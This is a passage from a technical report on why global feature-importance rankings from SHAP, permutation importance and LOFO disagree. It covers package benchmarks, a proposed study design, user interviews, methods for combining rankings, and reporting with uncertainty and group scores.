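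Suppose SHAP ranks income first for the bank's model and permutation importance ranks loan size first. There is a mismatch at the first check, because SHAP explains the predicted risk and permutation importance measures the loss. The bank can report that the rankings differ, but not that one method failed. If two SHAP packages disagree instead, the bank can run both on the same model output and background rows, with more computation for each. Any remaining difference probably comes from a fault in one package or a different definition in its code.

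Sarpong and Commey also propose a ten-item reporting checklist, which includes random seeds, the approximation budget and a test of whether explanations change when the model does. For global rankings, one such test is to retrain the model on shuffled labels. Permutation importance and LOFO scores on held-out rows should then be close to zero, but mean absolute SHAP may not be, because the model's predictions can still vary with the noise it learned.

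### What xplainfi makes comparable

The R package xplainfi, by Burk and colleagues, handles much of this protocol for loss-based methods. It computes permutation importance, conditional permutation, LOFO and both versions of SAGE from the same four inputs: a dataset, a learning algorithm, a set of splits and a loss. If the user supplies an untrained model, the package trains a new one on each split and averages the scores, but it can also compute permutation importance for a model that is already trained. With several of the methods, it can remove features as a group. It keeps the separate scores from each split and repeat.

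It doesn't compute mean absolute SHAP, so a comparison that includes SHAP needs a second package, with the rows and models carefully matched between the two. It also works only with models from the mlr3 family of R packages.

Burk and colleagues tested whether different packages return the same scores for the same method. They used four types of model and 25 repeats, with the same training and test rows for every package. On simulated data with correlated features, permutation and conditional permutation scores were almost identical across packages, except for the permutation scores from vip. Those scores differed, probably because vip used the square root of the loss, but they gave the same ranking.

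Agreement was weaker on the bicycle rental data. Permutation scores still matched well, but xplainfi and the Python package fippy gave different conditional scores for the year and working-day features, probably because both packages treated these categories as normally distributed numbers in slightly different ways. Marginal SAGE scores from the original sage package also showed a different pattern from the other two packages' scores. So even two packages that should agree may not do so on real data with categorical features.

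The benchmark compared implementations of the same method rather than different methods. It left out LOFO because the only comparable package, vimp, differed too much in its losses, models and splits. LOFO therefore still needs to be checked against a second implementation, which could be a short script that deletes a column and retrains the model.

### A design for 40 datasets

The following design combines 30 real datasets with 10 simulated ones. The numbers are reasonable starting points, and a pilot on a few other datasets could improve them.

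| Choice | Setting | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | How well do mean absolute SHAP, permutation importance and LOFO agree for tuned models? | Choosing the most striking pair afterwards |
| Controls | A second implementation of each method, and a random ranking | Mistaking a coding fault for disagreement |
| Real datasets | 10 each with 8–19, 20–49 and 50–212 features; in each group, 6 binary classification and 4 regression; one per family | Confusing task type with feature count, or counting one source many times |
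| Simulated datasets | A baseline with 20 independent features; three levels each of correlation, interaction and feature count, changed separately; 20 fresh samples of each; a few extra combinations as a side study | Attributing an effect to the wrong property |
| Models | Linear, random forest, boosted trees and neural network, all tuned | Generalising from one type of model |
| Accuracy floor | 90% of the best model's improvement over a constant prediction | Explaining models that learned little |
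| Splits | Five per real dataset, the same for every method and suited to the data | Confusing differences in rows with differences in methods |
| Removal and scoring | Marginal removal for SHAP and permutation importance; a shared loss for permutation importance and LOFO; original features, not encoded columns | Hidden differences in software defaults |
| Budget | Until self-agreement reaches 0.95 or a fixed limit | Mistaking noise for disagreement |
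| Agreement measures | Spearman correlation and top-5 overlap, both adjusted for chance | Favouring datasets with few features |
| Analysis | One average per pair and dataset, with a bootstrap over the real datasets; a multilevel model as a secondary analysis | Treating related correlations as independent |
| Publication | Code, raw scores, seeds, and every excluded dataset and model | Leaving later readers unable to find a fault |

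TabArena can supply 23 of the 30 real datasets. The other seven, all regression datasets with 20 or more features, would have to come from BeyondArena or another source.

LOFO would take up much of the computing time. The real datasets would have about 1,500 features in total, so four types of model and five splits would require about 30,000 extra training runs. The main simulated datasets would add about 22,000. Most of the runs on real data would come from the 10 datasets with the most features, so a study with less computing time could use fewer splits on those datasets.

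If the average correlation between two methods' rankings has a standard deviation of 0.25 across datasets, 30 real datasets would give a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.09. That is narrow enough to distinguish strong from weak agreement, but not an average of 0.75 from one of 0.80. Halving the interval would take about 120 datasets, and adding more splits of the same 30 would barely narrow it.

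## What should a user conclude when rankings agree or disagree?

Data scientists often see explanations conflict, but few have a settled way of dealing with it. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They usually looked at the top 5 to 10 features. Twenty-one considered the features on that list the most critical information, and 18 also paid close attention to their order.

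### How data scientists handle conflicts

In a separate online study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of explanations for predictions by a neural network trained on the COMPAS data. Participants who thought a pair disagreed said which explanation they would rely on and why. They chose KernelSHAP 67% of the time when it was in the pair, and Gradient × Input only 7% of the time. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or publication date, and about another third concerned their own intuition about the features. In a further 23%, participants said that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. None of these reasons shows whether an explanation describes the network correctly.

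The paper also reports that 86% of responses described either using an arbitrary rule or having no way to resolve disagreements. That figure comes from only 14 people who had encountered disagreements in their own work. Seven had a personal rule, five had no solution and two used a fidelity metric.

The experiments compared six local methods on two tabular datasets, a dataset of news articles and a dataset of images. For the COMPAS network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on some predictions. KernelSHAP's disagreements with other methods there can't be due to too few samples, because with seven features the researchers could try all 128 feature sets.

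These figures don't carry over to global rankings, since local differences can cancel out over a dataset. But the tendency of methods to agree when they measure similar things probably does. Plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and both measure how steeply the output changes with a feature. Gradient × Input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, and both also take the feature's value into account. Agreement between the two pairs was poor.

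### What agreement is worth

If KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP both rank income first for the bank's model, the bank learns mainly that the sampling and software worked. The two methods estimate nearly the same quantity, so they would probably agree even if that quantity didn't answer the bank's question.

Agreement among SHAP, permutation importance and LOFO is more informative than any one of the rankings. If all three rank income first, income changes the predictions most, shuffling it reduces accuracy most, and the other features are least able to make up for its removal. The methods also have different weaknesses. Permutation importance can overrate correlated features, LOFO can underrate them, and SHAP can give a high score to a feature that doesn't improve accuracy. One of these problems alone is unlikely to put income first on all three lists.

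*XALIGN* (2026), which presents a visual tool for comparing explanations, similarly treats agreement across methods as evidence that a result isn't an artefact of one technique, but not as proof that the relationship the model learned is correct or causal. The methods in its case studies include TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME. TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP both estimate SHAP values, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated methods would be.

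Even strong agreement applies only to the model the bank tested. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared models that made the same predictions on 20 datasets. In 76.8% of comparisons, the two models' top three features differed by at least one, and in 8.0% they had none in common. Two unrelated rankings of ten features would have different top threes 99% of the time, so the 76.8% is less bad than it sounds. The differences can still matter. In one example, sex was among the top three features for a logistic regression but not for an XGBoost model, so only the logistic regression would raise concern in a fairness audit.

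### What disagreement can reveal

Once the bank has ruled out mismatched rows, losses and outputs, the pattern of disagreement can suggest a cause.

| Pattern | Likely cause | Check | What the bank can say |
|---|---|---|---|
| High under SHAP and permutation importance, low under LOFO | Correlated features | Remove the correlated features together and retrain | The model uses the feature but could largely replace it |
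| Higher under permutation importance than under SHAP | Interaction | Rank the features within regions, or score the interacting features as a group | The feature matters largely in combination with others |
| High under SHAP, near zero or negative under permutation importance on held-out rows | Overfitting | Compare permutation scores on training and held-out rows | The feature changes predictions without improving them |
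| The order changes when the same method runs again | Noise | Add draws, rows or retrained models | The features are tied, as far as the bank can tell |

These patterns are only clues, because each can have another cause. Ewald and colleagues show this for the first pattern with two simulated features that were almost identical and unrelated to the label. A linear model with interactions explained 99.7% of the variance on test data, but it included the terms 0.36x₁ − 0.36x₂. On unshuffled rows, these terms nearly cancel. Shuffling either feature stops them from cancelling, so permutation importance rated both as relevant.

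LOFO would be near zero here, as it is for a useful feature with a close substitute. The bank can tell the two cases apart by training a model on the feature alone. The useful feature will usually predict the label to some extent, but x₁ won't.

The second pattern may mean that a single global ranking is the wrong summary. When Herbinger and colleagues split the hourly bicycle rental data into regions, the year mattered more than temperature on working days, while temperature mattered more on non-working days, outside the early morning. Reporting these two orders separately is more useful than averaging them.

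### Choosing a method for the purpose

If the methods still disagree, the user should rely on the one that answers the original question.

| Purpose | Suitable method | What a clearly positive score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Check what a deployed model uses | Marginal SHAP or permutation importance on that model | The feature changes the predictions (SHAP), or the model's accuracy depends on it (permutation importance) |
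| Save money by dropping a feature | LOFO, recalculated after each removal | The retrained model predicts worse without the feature |
| Find features related to the label | A model trained on each feature alone, compared with a constant prediction | The feature predicts the label by itself |
| Find features that add information to the rest | Conditional permutation or LOFO | The feature carries information the others lack |

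The last two rows follow Ewald and colleagues, who use the example of a doctor studying biomarkers. The doctor may want to know which biomarkers are associated with a disease, or whether the best predictions require measuring a particular one. The doctor may also want to know whether a chosen set of other biomarkers could replace it. To find out, the doctor can train one model on the chosen set and another on the set plus that biomarker, then compare their losses.

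Conditional permutation has an advantage over LOFO when a scientist wants to show that a feature adds information. If the feature adds none, a replacement value drawn to fit the other features has the same relationship to the label as the real value, so the average loss stays the same for any model, good or bad. A score clearly above zero is therefore evidence that the feature adds information, as long as the replacement values come from the right distribution. LOFO supports this conclusion only if both of its models are close to the best possible.

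A score of zero is harder to interpret because the model may have missed a real relationship. For conditional permutation and LOFO, Ewald and colleagues show that if the models are the best possible under cross-entropy, a zero means the feature adds no information about the label beyond the other features. This doesn't hold under squared error, because a feature that affects only the label's spread, not its mean, also scores zero.

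They apply these rules to the daily bicycle rental data, where permutation importance and LOCO ranked the features differently. They warn that the top features under permutation importance may only share information with other features. From the LOCO scores, they conclude that weather, season, temperature, month, wind speed and weekday all add information about rentals, which assumes that the random forests are nearly optimal. But the paper's introduction puts humidity and the number of days since the start of the records in LOCO's top six, so one of the paper's two descriptions of the LOCO results must be wrong.

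None of these methods shows what would happen to the outcome if someone changed a feature. Symptoms can help predict a disease, but treating them may not cure it. Sarpong and Commey found published papers that misread a feature's score as the change in the prediction from raising that feature by one unit. If income ranks first in a bank's default model, the bank still doesn't know whether a pay rise would make a borrower less likely to default.

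### Combining several rankings

Users who don't want to choose between the rankings can combine them, most simply by averaging each feature's ranks. In the earlier correlation example, SHAP and permutation importance ranked the features x₁, x₂, x₃, while LOFO ranked them x₃, x₁, x₂. The average ranks are 1.33 for x₁ and 2.33 for both x₂ and x₃.

It is hard to say what that tie means, because dropping x₃ and retraining reduces accuracy about four times as much as dropping x₂, whereas shuffling x₂ reduces it more than shuffling x₃. The tie also depends on which methods are combined. If we add conditional permutation, which agrees with LOFO, x₃ ranks above x₂.

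*AGREE* (Pirie, Wiratunga and colleagues, 2023) combines explanations from several methods, giving more weight to methods that agree with the others. They tested this on neural networks for eight datasets, with methods that included LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients. They used the combined scores as feature weights in a nearest-neighbour model, which predicts a row's label from the most similar rows. For global explanations, the weighting did no better than a plain average, and one version did worse on one dataset. For local explanations, it matched or beat the plain average on seven of the eight datasets.

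The gain is small and the test is indirect, because weights that help a nearest-neighbour model may not describe the neural network. The printed formulas also appear to give the most important feature rank 1 and then use the ranks directly as weights, which would give that feature the least influence. The code may reverse the ranks, but someone should check this before relying on the results.

Weighting by agreement can also make the original problem worse. In our example, LOFO would get the least weight, although it is the right method for deciding which feature to drop. *WISCA* (2025) objects to voting and rank-based schemes because they ignore the size of the scores. Its own scheme combines rescaled scores and, for local explanations, also uses the model's prediction for each row. But rescaling doesn't make different quantities comparable, so the objection about mixed questions still applies.

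Combining rankings can be useful. Averaging two estimates of the same quantity reduces noise, much as averaging one method over many models does. A user who is choosing features for further study can also take every feature that ranks near the top of any list. This keeps pairs of useful but interchangeable features, which LOFO alone would rank low, and the user doesn't have to decide which method is correct.

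### Training models so that explanations agree

Schwarzschild and colleagues changed the model instead of the explanations. They trained neural networks both to predict well and to make two local methods, plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, give correlated scores. A setting controls how much weight training gives to this agreement.

On the California housing data, the share of feature pairs that these two methods put in the same order rose from 87% to 96%. Agreement also improved between methods not used in the training. For SmoothGrad and LIME, it rose from 56%, barely above the 50% expected by chance, to 79%. On an electricity dataset, the change reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points. On all three datasets in the study, the networks remained more accurate than a linear model.

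This training could make explanations agree without making them better. To check for this, Schwarzschild and colleagues added random features that couldn't help with prediction. On the electricity data, LIME put at least one of them in its top five for 11.8% of predictions without this training and 9.1% with it. Random rankings would do so more than 98% of the time. The agreement therefore didn't come from meaningless scores, but the test doesn't show whether the real features are in the right order.

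The researchers could also reply that the explanations disagree less because the new network is simpler. Its output did become closer to linear, but ordinary weight decay, which keeps a network's weights small, made networks similarly linear with almost no gain in agreement. Linearity therefore can't fully account for the improvement.

Training a model for agreement may not resolve the main conflict between global rankings. The model in our correlation example is already linear, yet SHAP and LOFO disagree about it because the data are correlated, and a simpler model doesn't remove that correlation. Training for agreement also makes agreement less useful as a check, because the user no longer knows whether the methods would have agreed without it. A bank that trains this way should report it and still compare the model's rankings under methods that weren't part of the training.

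### Reporting more than a ranking

A ranking is easier to interpret if the report also gives each score's uncertainty. Suppose that leaving out age raises the loss by an average of 0.02 over 1,000 held-out loans, with a standard deviation of 0.5 across loans. The 95% interval runs from about −0.01 to 0.05, so the bank can't conclude that age helps. To claim that income matters more than age, the bank needs an interval for the difference between their scores, which it can calculate from the differences on each loan.

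Ewald and colleagues review several kinds of interval. Some describe only models trained on one fixed set of rows, while others use cross-validation to describe the learning algorithm. If the analyst retrains on overlapping samples, a simple interval is too narrow and must be corrected. Testing many features also requires the usual correction for false positives. Burk and colleagues include statistical inference in their R package, so users don't have to write these tests themselves.

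Strongly correlated features should also have a group score. The bank removes the whole group, retrains the model and reports the rise in loss next to the scores for the individual features. In the correlation example, comparing the joint score of 3.43 with the separate scores of 0.19 and 0.15 shows that the model needs one of the two features but not necessarily both. The bank should choose the groups using correlations or subject knowledge before it sees the scores.

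*φ-Table* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a fuller report for global SHAP in regression tasks. The analyst selects the features with the highest mean absolute SHAP values and fits a linear regression of the model's predictions on those features. The table lists each feature's SHAP importance, regression coefficient, confidence interval and p-value. It also reports the regression's fidelity, which is the share of the variation in the model's predictions that the regression reproduces, and its stability, which measures how little the coefficients change when the rows are resampled.

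The coefficients add information about direction that a ranking lacks. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent standard normal features and the model's prediction is

f = (x₁² − 1) + 0.5x₂

Mean absolute SHAP is 0.97 for x₁ and 0.40 for x₂, so x₁ ranks first. But x₁ raises the prediction at both extremes, so its regression coefficient is zero, while the standardized coefficient for x₂ is 0.33. The regression's fidelity is 0.11, so a straight-line summary misses most of what the model does.

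Kim and colleagues tried the table on random forests for seven datasets. For a power plant dataset, every selected feature had a clear direction and fidelity was 0.98. For the bicycle rental dataset, 36% of the selected features had intervals that included zero, and fidelity was 0.40. California housing had a fairly high fidelity of 0.78 in the stability experiment but the least stable coefficients, so the two checks can lead to different conclusions.

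The intervals don't account for using SHAP to select the features, and they describe one trained model. In a test with generated labels, they contained the reference coefficient at least 97% of the time on six datasets but only 75% on California housing. The table also shows only features selected by SHAP alone. Adding columns for permutation importance and LOFO, with intervals and for all the features, would let readers see where the methods disagree.
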